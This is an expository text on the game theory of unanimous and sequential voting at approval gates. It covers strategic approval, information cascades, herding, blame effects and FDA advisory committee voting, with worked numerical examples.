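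In larger groups, this makes blocks more informative to an observer and approvals less informative. A block multiplies the odds that the design is unsafe by about 3.5 with twelve reviewers and 3.9 with a hundred. An approval multiplies the odds that it is safe by 1.35 with twelve reviewers and by only 1.04 with a hundred.

Duggan and Martinelli show that in this example the probabilities of both mistakes are the same for any number of reviewers, so the extra tests don't improve the decision. With these values, 0.84 per cent of unsafe designs pass and 70 per cent of safe ones fail, just as they would with one reviewer testing one component. These rates are also the limits in the two-signal model.

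Duggan and Martinelli also ask when unanimity makes it more likely that a proposal that has passed is unsafe. Their answer uses hazard rates, which in this example are the chance that a component that has lasted so far will break in the next moment. The hazard rate for an unsafe design is always four times that for a safe one. They prove that if this ratio stays constant or rises with the signal over the relevant range, unanimity gives a higher ratio of unsafe to safe approvals than any other voting rule. The condition doesn't always hold, and in a later version of the paper, Duggan and Martinelli (1999) give an example in which the bias is reversed.

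The poor performance of large groups also depends on a limit to how strong the evidence against a proposal can be. The 1999 version shows that without such a limit, mistakes under unanimity may disappear as the group grows. *Convergence results for unanimous voting* (Martinelli 2002) derives a condition that must hold for unanimous voters to reach the decision that perfectly informed ones would, equivalent to one Paul Milgrom found in 1979 for auctions of a single prize. It also gives an example in which the group need not be very large to come close. In *Informative voting and condorcet jury theorems with a continuum of types* (Meirowitz 2002), private evidence can leave a voter anywhere from certain that a proposal is bad to certain that it is good, and large groups almost surely decide correctly, even under unanimity.

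A simple case shows why conclusive evidence matters. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and only unsafe proposals have a fatal flaw. Each reviewer independently has a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Anyone who finds it knows the proposal is unsafe, so no number of approvals could change her mind. If none of twelve reviewers finds one, the odds of safety are 1.25¹², or nearly fifteen to one, so those who found nothing are right to approve.

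Every safe proposal then passes. An unsafe one passes 7 per cent of the time with twelve reviewers and 0.5 per cent of the time with twenty-four. One reviewer's discovery is enough to show that a proposal is unsafe, and under unanimity she can block it, whereas under a 7-of-12 rule the others could outvote her. Whether unanimity is a bad rule for reviewers with a common goal therefore depends partly on what they are looking for, because it works much better for finding decisive flaws than for combining moderately reliable opinions.

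### A laboratory test

All of this assumes that reviewers can work out what it would imply if their vote decided the outcome. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested whether people do this in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They varied group size (three or six), the voting rule (majority or unanimity), and whether participants could deliberate before voting.

Participants had to decide which of two jars the experimenter had chosen, and the task didn't mention juries. Seven of the ten balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. Each participant privately saw the colour of one ball drawn from the chosen jar, so the signals were correct 70 per cent of the time. Since the two jars were equally likely and the two kinds of mistake equally bad, a participant who voted sincerely would vote for the jar that matched the ball.

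Under unanimity and without deliberation, many didn't. The table shows the results as approvals and compares them with the formula for σ, using *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5.

| Reviewers | Predicted approval on bad evidence | Observed approval on bad evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 36% |
| 6 | 65% | 48% |

Participants approved against their own evidence far too often for occasional slips to explain it, and they did so more in the larger group, as the theory predicts. With six people, however, they did so considerably less often than they would have in equilibrium.

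Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that groups made fewer mistakes equivalent to passing an unsafe proposal under unanimity than under majority rule. The model predicts this for three reviewers, with 14 per cent of unsafe proposals passing under unanimity and 22 per cent under majority rule. For six reviewers, the results contradicted the model, which predicts that 19 per cent would pass under unanimity and only 7 per cent under a rule requiring four approvals.

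Small departures from equilibrium can reverse that prediction. Suppose that six reviewers approve on bad evidence 48 per cent of the time, as in the experiment, and that one in ten of those with good evidence blocks by mistake. An unsafe proposal then passes about 5 per cent of the time under unanimity, because a single block stops it. If a proposal needs only four approvals and reviewers intend to follow their evidence, but one in ten votes the wrong way, the share of unsafe proposals that pass rises from 7 per cent without mistakes to 11 per cent.

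Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain their data with a model of this kind, called quantal response equilibrium. In it, people usually choose the better option but sometimes err, especially when the error barely lowers their payoff, and everyone allows for the others' errors. The model accounts for both the individual votes and the group decisions in the groups that didn't deliberate. The experiment supports the claim that people vote strategically at a gate, but not the prediction that larger groups will pass more unsafe proposals under unanimity than under majority rule.

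Errors also make blocks less informative. With the error rates assumed for the six-reviewer gate, about one block in six comes from someone whose evidence was good. A block therefore multiplies the odds that a proposal is unsafe by only 1.7, compared with 2.3 if reviewers never blocked on good evidence. The unanimity rule protects the group from mistaken approvals, but it also lets a single mistaken block stop a proposal. Under the same assumptions, nearly four out of five safe proposals fail.

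## What changes when reviewers vote openly one after another

Dekel and Piccione prove that reviewers at an approval gate have no reason to vote differently when they vote openly in turn than when they can't see each other's votes. The bakery's partners reasoned about each other's votes on the oven without seeing them. If they vote openly in turn, the third partner knows that the other two have approved, while the first still has to guess. Neither has reason to change how much they rely on their own evidence or their colleagues' votes.

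### Why seeing the approvals changes nothing

Dekel and Piccione compare a secret ballot with every open order, including orders in which several reviewers vote at once. If a way of voting gives the proposal some chance of passing and is an equilibrium in one of these procedures, it is an equilibrium in all of them. The only exception is how reviewers would vote after someone has blocked, when their votes no longer matter.

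The proof looks at what a reviewer gains by approving instead of blocking. Given her own evidence, her expected gain is

(chance that all the others approve) × (expected value of the proposal if all the others approve).

In an open vote, each approval she sees raises the first factor, because fewer reviewers are left who might block. The second factor stays the same, because it was already calculated assuming those approvals. Since the first factor is positive, it can make her gain or loss larger but can't change which it is, so the vote that was best in the secret ballot is still best.

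In the oven example, when all three partners use the same equilibrium strategy, each approval doubles the odds that the oven will pay. The table shows what a partner with a bad signal believes at each turn.

| Turn | Approvals seen | Chance that the oven will pay | The same chance if everyone else approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Second | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| Third | 2 | 50% | 50% |

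The third partner is much more optimistic than the first, but each votes based on the last column, which doesn't change.

In a larger group, votes can reflect beliefs even less closely. In the twelve-reviewer equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy, if the first reviewer has a bad signal, she approves the proposal 58 per cent of the time, even though she thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it is safe. If the last reviewer has a bad signal but has seen eleven approvals, he thinks the chance is 90 per cent and still blocks the proposal 42 per cent of the time.

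An observer can therefore use the position of the first block to estimate how likely the proposal is to be safe. The chance is 20 per cent if the first reviewer blocks, 56 per cent if the sixth is the first to block, and 90 per cent if the twelfth is.

### Why other voting rules are different

The proof holds even if the reviewers differ in expertise, want different things, and have overlapping evidence. At a gate, a vote matters only if everyone else approves, so each reviewer can decide how to vote by assuming that all the others approve.

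Under majority rule, a vote matters when the others are evenly split, and who is on which side may be important. Suppose an expert and two novices vote. If one novice votes last and sees that the other two disagree, she will probably want to side with the expert. In a secret ballot, she couldn't tell which way the expert had voted.

For rules other than unanimity, Dekel and Piccione therefore assume that the voters are alike. They show that any equilibrium of the secret ballot in which everyone uses the same informative strategy is also an equilibrium in every open order. But an open vote may have other equilibria, and when abilities differ, the order can affect how well the group decides. *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (2020) finds that under majority rule, open voting in the best order is at least as reliable as a secret ballot if the members' abilities differ enough, but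 that the secret ballot is more reliable if their abilities are very similar.

Open voting can also help because later reviewers may learn from earlier votes. Suppose each of three reviewers has a signal that is correct 80 per cent of the time. Two approvals are enough to pass a proposal, but the reviewers need to be 90 per cent sure that it is safe. Two good signals and one bad one make it only 80 per cent likely to be safe, so the proposal should pass only if all three signals are good.

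Dekel and Piccione describe an equilibrium of open, sequential voting that does better than any secret ballot under the same rule. The first reviewer votes the opposite of her evidence. If she approves, the other two infer that her signal was bad, and both vote no. If she votes no, they infer that it was good and follow their own signals, so the proposal passes only if all three signals are good.

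At a gate, where a single "no" defeats the proposal, the first reviewer can't use a "no" to inform later reviewers, because her vote would end the process. While the decision is still open, later reviewers can see only approvals, which they had already taken into account.

### What the theorem assumes

Dekel and Piccione assume that there are only two options and that each reviewer votes once. With more options, a vote could matter in several ways, and the early votes would show which was likely. In their model, reviewers don't discuss the proposal or hold a straw vote first, and they care only about the outcome, not about how their votes look to others.

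Even a small cost of voting can make the order matter if people may abstain. *Sequential Voting with Abstention* (Battaglini, 2004) shows that open and secret votes then generally have no equilibria in common. If the cost is small and the group requires a suitable number of votes, the secret ballot aggregates information better than any equilibrium of the open vote. *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing of Voting Mechanisms* reports laboratory experiments with costly voting in which most of the qualitative predictions held, but participants departed significantly from the equilibrium strategies in both kinds of vote.

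The theorem also takes the reviewers' evidence as given, but in practice they may have to spend days examining a proposal to get any. With an open vote, a reviewer can wait to see whether someone blocks before starting work, and may be tempted to do less if several colleagues have approved. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, note that people are more inclined to copy others when getting their own information takes effort or money.

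### When everyone blocks because everyone else does

The theorem leaves out equilibria in which the proposal has no chance of passing, such as the one in which everyone blocks. In a secret ballot, this equilibrium exists even if everybody wants the proposal to pass and knows that the others do too.

An open vote can rule this out. Suppose all three partners want to open the bakery on Sundays, and each knows that the others do. If the first two approve, the third partner's vote decides, so she approves. The second foresees this, so he approves if the first does, which gives the first good reason to approve too. Sloth (1990), in *Non-Cooperative Models of Voting*, proves more generally that when there are two options, the subgame-perfect outcomes of an open vote are the same as the "sophisticated" outcomes of a secret one, which voters reach by discarding dominated votes.

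An open vote is less certain to solve the problem when the reviewers have private evidence. Suppose everyone is expected to block, but the first two partners approve the oven. The third has to decide what these unexpected votes mean. If she treats them as slips that reveal nothing, a good signal makes her 80 per cent confident that the oven will be profitable. If approving a bad oven is as serious a mistake as blocking a good one, she will therefore approve, so it is not an equilibrium for everyone always to block.

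But if the partners needed to be 90 per cent sure, she would still block unless she took the earlier approvals as signs of good evidence. Nobody expected those approvals, so an equilibrium can allow her to interpret them either way. When the threshold is high, a group can therefore remain stuck in this equilibrium even though everyone votes openly.

### Reviewers with different roles

The reviewers can also adopt different strategies, with some following their evidence and the rest always approving. Dekel and Piccione show that when all voters share a goal and each receives one of two possible signals, an equilibrium of this kind is best for the group.

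In the gate with twelve reviewers, signals are correct 80 per cent of the time and the threshold is 0.9, so approving is worthwhile only if the odds of safety are better than nine to one. Suppose *k* reviewers follow their evidence and the other 12 − *k* always approve.

- A reviewer who follows her evidence must be willing to block on a bad signal. If she is pivotal, the other *k* − 1 have good signals, so the odds are 4ᵏ⁻². This is below nine only if *k* is at most 3.
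- A reviewer who always approves must be willing to do so on a bad signal. If he is pivotal, all *k* have good signals, so the odds are 4ᵏ⁻¹. This is above nine only if *k* is at least 3.

So exactly three reviewers follow their evidence. An unsafe proposal passes only if all three have misleading signals, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. A safe proposal fails if at least one of the three has a misleading signal, which has probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

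The table shows what would happen with other values of *k*. The average cost weights the two kinds of mistake by 0.9 and 0.1, as before.

| Reviewers who follow their evidence | Unsafe proposals that pass | Safe proposals that fail | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.100 |
| 2 | 4% | 36% | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 49% | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 59% | 0.030 |
| 12 | 0.0000004% | 93% | 0.047 |

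When all twelve reviewers use the same strategy, the average loss is 0.036. When three follow their evidence, slightly more unsafe proposals pass, but far fewer safe ones fail. The results are still much worse than under the 7-of-12 rule, where the loss is 0.003, because the group doesn't use the other nine reviewers' evidence.

The error rates are the same for any group of three or more because any additional reviewers approve. In the equilibrium with identical strategies, adding reviewers does change the error rates.

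The equilibrium with unequal roles is also more stable. Dekel and Piccione prove that, barring ties, it is the only kind of secret-ballot equilibrium that no reviewer can depart from without making the group worse off. When all reviewers use the same strategy, a reviewer with bad evidence loses nothing by always approving or always blocking. Dekel and Piccione therefore question the usual focus on equilibria with identical strategies.

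However, the reviewers have to know who has which role. If each of the twelve believes that three others are following their evidence, they will all approve everything. If each believes that they are one of the three, 93 per cent of safe proposals will fail. A group that votes in secret would have to settle the roles beforehand, while one that votes openly can let the first three follow their evidence. Ali, Goeree and colleagues suggest in *Information Aggregation and Equilibrium Selection in Committees* (2007) that voting openly one after another may make such equilibria more salient. The order doesn't change which equilibria exist, but it may affect which one people play.

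An observer also needs to know which approvals are informative, and the record doesn't show this. If the proposal passes, the three informative approvals make the odds of safety 4³, or 64 to one, and the other nine don't change those odds.

### Why the record can look like herding

Suppose the first three reviewers follow their evidence and approve, and the other nine then approve regardless of their own evidence. Anyone watching would probably conclude that the nine were copying the first three.

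*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new product. They see what earlier people chose but not why, and each person's payoff depends only on their own choice. People follow the crowd in an information cascade, which begins when someone's best choice no longer depends on their own private information.

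Suppose the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person's signal is correct 80 per cent of the time. If the first person adopts the product, she must have had a good signal, so the odds that it is good are four to one. The second person adopts it if his signal is good. If his signal is bad, the two signals cancel out, and he tosses a coin. He is therefore 90 per cent likely to adopt a good product and 60 per cent likely to adopt a bad one, so if he adopts it, the odds rise to six to one.

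A third person with a bad signal would still put the odds that the product is good at 1.5 to one, so she adopts it whatever her signal. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her signal, and the fourth person is in the same position. Even after a thousand people have adopted the product, the odds are still six to one, and about one cascade in seven leads everyone to the wrong choice.

The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a more serious case, in which patients refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. It also distinguishes a cascade from a herd, in which everyone behaves alike from some point on. If people could see one another's signals, they would eventually form a herd too, but on the right choice. Uniform behaviour therefore does not prove that people have stopped using their own evidence.

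At the gate, the nine reviewers who always approve ignore their signals, and they would do so even if they voted first or in secret, so the approvals they have seen are not the reason. In the cascade model, by contrast, people would follow their own signals if they all chose at the same time.

In a cascade, each person who ignores their own evidence deprives later people of useful information. But if one of the nine reviewers started to follow her evidence, she would block too many safe proposals, and the average loss would rise from 0.028 to 0.030.

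Dekel and Piccione attribute the difference between sequential voting and a cascade to the payoffs. A person in a cascade has no reason to care what later people do, because their choices don't affect her. A reviewer's payoff depends on the group's decision, which later votes can change, so she has to consider the evidence of those who have yet to vote as well as the votes already cast.

### Herding when the group decides together

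Herding is still possible in a vote. In *Herding with Collective Preferences*, Ali and Kartik (2011) model people who act in turn and care about one another's choices as well as their own. The model includes votes with any required share of approvals. They prove that it is an equilibrium for each voter to vote as she would if her vote alone decided the matter, given her own signal and the earlier votes.

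Suppose a large group votes openly by majority rule, with even starting odds, equally serious mistakes and signals that are correct 80 per cent of the time. At first, people follow their signals. Once one option leads by two votes, everyone who has yet to vote supports it regardless of their evidence. The wrong option gets this lead first with probability

0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.8²) = 1/17,

or about 6 per cent. If everyone voted by their own signals, a large group would almost never choose the wrong option. Mark Fey and Jörgen Wit had already shown that both ways of voting are equilibria in this case, so theory alone doesn't settle whether the group will herd.

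Surprisingly, voters don't try to prevent a herd. Ali and Kartik show that a voter whose evidence favours the proposal can't gain by voting no to keep the others from supporting it too soon and ignoring their own evidence. If her false vote sets off a herd against the proposal, the others have counted it as evidence against, when she knows her evidence was in favour. Once she corrects for this, she has no reason to want fewer votes for the proposal. If a herd in favour begins despite her vote, the case for the proposal is even stronger than the others think.

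At an approval gate, the same behaviour has less effect on the result. If good and bad proposals are equally likely and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the first two reviewers follow their evidence, and if both approve, everyone else does too. By Dekel and Piccione's theorem, a secret ballot also has an equilibrium in which two designated reviewers follow their evidence and the others always approve. The later reviewers in an open vote may be responding to what they have seen, but the same proposals pass as would if the reviewers had agreed on their roles in advance.

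If reviewers must be 90 per cent confident that the proposal is safe before approving it, and they start at even odds, everyone blocks in Ali and Kartik's equilibrium. The first reviewer's evidence can make her at most 80 per cent confident, so she blocks regardless of what she sees. The others would ignore an unexpected approval and block too. If the reviewers started out 75 per cent confident, the first two would follow their evidence, and the others would approve if both of them approved.

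Ali and Kartik assume that all voters have the same threshold and equally accurate signals. They also describe only one equilibrium, and in many versions of their model little is known about whether others exist. But their result covers some voters that Dekel and Piccione's theorem doesn't. For example, herding is still an equilibrium when voters care a little about whether their own vote was right as well as about the outcome.

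### A laboratory comparison of open and secret votes

Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2008) compared open and secret votes in groups of three and six. Some groups kept the same members throughout the session, while others had new members drawn each round. Every group needed a unanimous vote to pass a proposal. Participants who voted openly could see the earlier votes but not the signals behind them.

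The experiments involved 222 people. Of these, 48 came from the earlier study by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, which supplied the data on secret votes in newly drawn groups. The other sessions used the same decision problem, but their signals were correct 67 per cent of the time instead of 70.

The table presents the results in terms of an approval gate. For the open votes, the figures for approval on bad evidence include only people who voted before anyone had blocked.

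| Group | Vote | Approval on bad evidence | Safe proposals that passed | Unsafe proposals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, newly drawn | Secret | 36% | 47% | 19% |
| 3, newly drawn | Open | 39% | 35% | 21% |
| 3, fixed | Secret | 35% | 39% | 6% |
| 3, fixed | Open | 44% | 50% | 22% |
| 6, newly drawn | Secret | 48% | 27% | 3% |
| 6, newly drawn | Open | 62% | 38% | 13% |
| 6, fixed | Secret | 52% | 27% | 1% |
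| 6, fixed | Open | 50% | 33% | 13% |

In an equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy, reviewers approve on bad evidence about 32 per cent of the time in groups of three and 66 per cent in groups of six, whether the vote is open or secret. Among the newly drawn groups of six, the approval rate was much closer to 66 per cent in the open vote than in the secret one. People may find it easier to take their colleagues' approvals into account when they can see them than when they have to imagine them. However, the fixed groups of six approved on bad evidence about equally often in both kinds of vote.

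Ali and colleagues note that groups of six passed more proposals of both kinds when they voted openly, which suggests that later voters may have copied earlier ones. They add that people with bad evidence often followed earlier approvals, but they don't give figures for each position in the voting order.

The averages in the table give mixed support for this. If everyone in the newly drawn groups of six had approved at the average rates, whatever their position, about 32 per cent of safe proposals and 14 per cent of unsafe ones would have passed in the open vote, which is fairly close to the actual results. In the fixed groups, the same calculation gives about 8 per cent of unsafe proposals for both kinds of vote, but 1 per cent actually passed in the secret votes and 13 per cent in the open ones. Copying could explain this difference, since it makes approvals more likely to occur together,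 but only about one unsafe proposal passed in the secret votes and ten in the open ones.

Even clear evidence of copying wouldn't contradict Dekel and Piccione's theorem, which allows for equilibria with unequal roles. If the first two reviewers in a group of six follow their evidence and the rest approve, about 45 per cent of safe proposals and 11 per cent of unsafe ones pass. When everyone uses the same strategy, the figures are 48 and 21 per cent. The groups of six that voted openly passed 13 per cent of unsafe proposals, closer to the result with unequal roles. To tell which equilibrium people were playing, if either, we would need to know how their votes varied with their position in the voting order.

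Ali and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, because the same people took part in many rounds and their decisions may have influenced one another. The comparison between open and secret votes in newly drawn groups also combines data from two universities, collected ten years apart with different software.

Ali and colleagues tested open voting only under unanimity, the rule under which the order of voting should matter least. Their results therefore don't show whether open voting leads to herding under majority rule, where a herd could make the group's decisions much worse. In the 2007 version of the paper, they planned to use data on majority rule in later work.

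## Reviewers who care about blame and reputation

The order of votes at an approval gate doesn't matter if reviewers care only about the result. But most people also care how their vote looks. A reviewer who blocks a popular proposal may annoy her colleagues, and one who approves a proposal that later fails may have to explain her vote.

### When blocking has a cost

Suppose three reviewers vote openly in turn, and whoever blocks the proposal loses *c* = 2. All three object to the proposal. Keeping the status quo is worth 3 to the first reviewer, 5 to the second and 1 to the third, and everyone knows this.

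If the first two approve, the third won't block, because he would lose 2 to gain 1. The second reviewer therefore can't rely on the third to block, so she blocks and is left with 5 − 2 = 3. The first reviewer could block and be left with 3 − 2 = 1. But he knows the second will block if he doesn't, so he approves and gets the full 3.

The same reasoning works for any number of reviewers. The last one whose gain from a block exceeds *c* knows that nobody after her will block, so she does. Everyone before her expects this and approves, however strongly they object. Changing the order may change who blocks, but the proposal still fails. If nobody's gain exceeds *c*, it passes. For example, if *c* is 2, three reviewers who would each gain 1.5 from a block let through a proposal that leaves them 4.5 worse off in total, although any of them could have stopped it by accepting a loss of 2.

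When blocking carried no penalty and the vote was final, unanimous approval showed that no reviewer preferred the status quo. Now it shows only that no reviewer would have gained more than *c* by blocking. A failed proposal is no easier to interpret. In the example, all three reviewers objected, but the record contains one approval and one block.

An open vote at least settles who will block. If the reviewers voted at the same time, the first two would each want to leave the block to the other. In one equilibrium only the first blocks, and in another only the second does. In a third, the first approves with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 2/3, and each probability makes the other reviewer indifferent between approving and blocking. The proposal then passes 4/15 of the time, or about 27 per cent, against the wishes of all three.

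Something similar happens in an open vote if the first reviewer isn't sure what the second will do. Suppose he thinks she will block with probability *p*. Approving is worth 3*p* to him and blocking is worth 1, so he approves if *p* is more than a third. If *p* is 60 per cent, he approves, and the proposal passes 40 per cent of the time, even though he would have blocked it if he had known she wouldn't.

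In general, a reviewer who would gain *g* from a block casts it if *g*(1 − *p*) > *c*, where *p* is the chance that somebody later will block. This chance can be high even if no single colleague is likely to block. If five reviewers are still to vote and each would block with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that all five approve is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. The first reviewer then blocks only if his gain is more than about 12, or six times the cost. An early block is therefore a sign that the reviewer objects strongly or doubts that later reviewers will block.

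### Legislators under pressure from their parties

Groseclose and Milyo (2013), in *Sincere versus sophisticated voting when legislators vote sequentially*, consider legislators who care about both the resulting policy and how they vote. In their earlier model, legislators can change their votes after seeing how the others have voted. The only possible equilibrium is then one in which everybody votes as if they weren't pivotal, so their views on the policy have no effect.

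Suppose a bill needs 51 of 100 votes. The ruling party wants it to pass, but its 60 members privately oppose it. The opposition wants it to fail, but its 40 members privately support it. Each member would rather vote with their party unless their own vote decides the result. If everyone votes with their party, the bill passes by 60 votes to 40. No member can change that result alone, so none has a reason to vote against their party.

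The result is different if members vote once each, in a fixed order. Bolle (2017), in *Simultaneous and Sequential Voting under General Decision Rules*, shows that each voter then follows the outside pressure unless their vote would decide the outcome if all later voters voted for their own preferred results. If the ruling party votes first, its first ten members vote for the bill. An eleventh vote would let the 40 supporters still to come pass it, so the party's other 50 members vote against it. Since the bill is now lost, the 40 who like it also vote against it to please their own party. It fails by 90 votes to 10.

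The sequential vote gives the same result as sincere voting would have, even though half of the individual votes are insincere. Bolle proves that the order of voting can change the votes but not the result. He extends Groseclose and Milyo's proof for majority rule to rules that give some voters more weight, require several majorities at once, or include vetoes. The proof assumes that voters know which side the others are on. Simultaneous voting is less reliable. In his analysis of the UN Security Council, where five permanent members have a veto, a proposal usually fails if a permanent member wants it to fail, but a proposal with enough genuine support to pass may also fail.

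Under Bolle's rule, the last reviewer at an approval gate who is willing to accept the blame for a block casts it. The recorded votes can also be the opposite of what the reviewers want. Suppose the first of two reviewers wants the proposal to pass but would rather not be seen approving it, and the second wants it to fail but would rather not be seen blocking it. If the first approved, the second would block. The first therefore blocks, because approving would be embarrassing and wouldn't save the proposal. The second, if she still gets to vote, approves.

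### Blame for approving something that fails

In other cases, blocking is the safer vote, because a blocked proposal cannot fail later. After the blood-pressure drug Posicor led to more than 140 deaths, newspapers singled out members of a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee who had voted for it. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2014) uses this case to motivate a model of blame. Every member gains *W* if a good product passes and loses *C* if a bad one does, and those who voted for the bad product lose a further *K*. If the committee rejects the product, nobody gains or loses anything.

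At an approval gate, everyone has voted for whatever passes, so *K* simply adds to the cost of a mistake. A reviewer approves only if the chance that the proposal is bad is below

*W* ÷ (*W* + *C* + *K*).

With *W* = 1 and *C* = 5, a reviewer who faces no blame approves a proposal if its chance of being bad is below 1/6, or about 17 per cent. If *K* is also 5, the limit falls to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. She then blocks proposals with a 10 or 15 per cent chance, although the group would do better to pass them.

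In the earlier example with twelve reviewers, reviewers in the equilibrium with identical strategies passed 0.69 per cent of unsafe proposals and blocked 65 per cent of safe ones. If blame doubles the reviewers' loss when an unsafe proposal passes, these figures become 0.28 and 71 per cent. Blame of this kind doesn't make the order of votes matter, because it arises only if everyone approves. The order does matter if blocking brings a loss, because only the reviewer who blocks bears it.

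Under majority rule, blame does more damage, because a member can vote no and hope that the others pass the proposal. Suppose all members have seen the same evidence, that it makes a product 90 per cent likely to be good, and that *W* = 1, *C* = 5 and *K* = 1. Passing the product is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to each member. A member who votes yes gains this 0.4 only when their vote decides the result, but bears an expected blame of 0.1 whenever the product passes. Voting yes is therefore worthwhile only if that vote decides the result in at least a quarter of the cases where the product passes.

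If everyone else votes yes, a member's vote is never decisive, so the member would vote no. So when all members use the same strategy, each votes yes with a probability that makes the share exactly a quarter.

| Members | Chance that each votes yes | Chance that the product passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 94% |
| 11 | 59% | 74% |
| 31 | 50% | 51% |
| 101 | 46% | 19% |

Every member wants the product to pass and, if deciding alone, would approve it despite the blame. At a gate, each approval is decisive whenever the product passes, so every member would approve if they expected the others to. Midjord and colleagues prove this for members who have shared their evidence, and add that these members would have no reason to misreport it. Under any other voting rule in the model, a large enough committee almost always rejects the product, however small *K* is.

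This result holds only if even the best available evidence is sometimes wrong. If a large committee's combined evidence revealed the truth, the risk of passing a bad product would shrink as fast as each member's chance of being pivotal, and a small *K* would do no harm. But experts on a drug panel all rely on the same clinical trials, which may have missed a rare side effect, so some risk remains however many experts vote.

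Midjord and colleagues also studied FDA committees and found that each additional member was associated with a 1.3 per cent lower chance that any given member would vote for approval. This fits the model, but the FDA can invite extra specialists to a meeting and may do so for drugs that are harder to judge, so a simple regression can't separate the two explanations.

In *Voting in large committees with disesteem payoffs* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2017), the published version of the model, members also lose esteem if they vote against a product that turns out to be good. A committee whose shared knowledge may be wrong can then accept too often or reject too often, depending on which kind of blame is greater. Rewarding members for voting correctly isn't generally enough to solve this problem. In later work, Midjord and Rodríguez Barraquer find that the size of the reward has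 to depend on what the committee chose and whether that choice was right.

### Agreeing in order to look well informed

Experts may also copy one another to protect their reputations. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, model experts who give their opinions in turn before somebody else makes the decision. The experts want to be thought well informed and don't care what is decided. Others judge them by comparing what they said with what turns out to be true. Each expert knows no more than anyone else about how good their own information is.

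In the simplest case, an expert says whatever is most likely to prove right. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and the first expert, whose signals are correct 70 per cent of the time, speaks in favour. The second expert's signals are correct 60 per cent of the time, and his signal is unfavourable. Given both signals, he thinks the proposal is 61 per cent likely to be good, so he speaks in favour too. He would have done so whichever signal he received, so listeners learn nothing from him. If his signals were correct 80 per cent of the time, he would put the chance at 37 per cent and speak against the proposal.

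An expert is worth hearing only if his evidence is strong enough to overturn what people already believe. Each informative opinion tends to move that belief further from even odds, until none of the remaining experts can credibly disagree.

So it matters who speaks first. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a rule in the Talmud under which the lesser judges speak first in capital cases, so that their seniors don't influence them. The table shows how often a decision-maker who listens to everyone would be right. Its figures hold if the starting odds are even, the signals are independent, and experts whose evidence exactly offsets what has been said follow their own evidence.

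| Accuracy of the experts, in speaking order | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 78% |
| 75%, 70%, 70% | 75% |
| 70%, 70%, 75% | 81% |
| 60%, 60%, 68%, 68% | 69% |
| 68%, 68%, 60%, 60% | 72% |

In the second row, the committee has a better expert than in the first but makes worse decisions, because neither colleague dares to contradict her. If she speaks last, she decides the outcome when the other two disagree. In the fourth row, however, the weaker experts should not go first. If they agree, the listeners become 69 per cent confident, which is just enough to stop both stronger experts from contradicting them.

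Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that having experts speak in order of increasing expertise is best only under special circumstances. They also show that with five or more experts of nearly equal ability, no speaking order reveals all the relevant information. With five experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the decision-maker is right 82 per cent of the time if they speak in turn and 84 per cent if they write down their opinions at the same time. Written opinions don't help if the listeners start out 75 per cent confident in one answer, because an expert with evidence against it would still expect to look wrong.

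In a sequential veto procedure, reviewers with the same motive would approve a proposal after a few others had approved it, whatever their own evidence. But the model assumes that everyone eventually learns whether the proposal was good, and a group may never learn this about a proposal it blocked. If nobody can prove a block wrong, reviewers have another reason to be cautious and block.

### Giving credit for early work

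An organisation might try to encourage honest, careful reviews by paying for them, but later reviews can make it hard to tell whether the first one was careful. Suppose the first reviewer reaches the right conclusion 90 per cent of the time if she works carefully and 60 per cent if she doesn't. Suppose also that later reviewers never overturn a correct conclusion and correct a wrong one with probability *d*.

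Careful work raises her chance of a bonus by 0.3 × (1 − *d*) if she gets it whenever the final decision is right, and by 0.3 × *d* if she gets it whenever the final decision agrees with her. When later reviewers catch 90 per cent of mistakes (*d* = 0.9), careful work adds only 3 percentage points under the first scheme, because the others would probably have corrected her mistakes anyway, but 27 under the second. When the others copy her, *d* is zero. The second scheme then gives her no incentive to be careful, since they agree with her whatever she says, while under the first careful work adds the full 30 points.

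At an approval gate where voting stops at the first block, later reviewers can correct a mistaken approval but not a mistaken block. A reviewer who gets a bonus for agreeing with the final decision could therefore guarantee the bonus by blocking every proposal.

### Evidence from FDA advisory committees

The FDA asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drug applications. The members vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe enough to approve, and the FDA considers the number of votes on each side. No member has a veto and the FDA doesn't have to follow the advice, so the committees can't show how people behave at an approval gate. They do provide evidence on whether experts follow earlier votes.

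Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, describe a change in how these committees vote. Until July 2007, members voted aloud in turn, often explaining their votes as they did so. Since then, they have voted at the same time, at first by raising their hands and from 2009 by machine, and have explained their votes afterwards. The FDA said it made the change because early votes might influence later ones, and because comments made during the vote might change how later members understood the question.

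The votes remained public, so the reform did nothing to shield members from blame. Urfalino and Costa found no sign that anyone had seriously considered a secret ballot, although critics had long worried about members' financial ties to drug companies. The FDA wanted each opinion and its reasons to be traceable to a particular expert. Both the agency and its critics believed that experts with such ties would come to share the companies' interests, in which case secrecy would hide their votes from scrutiny without changing them.

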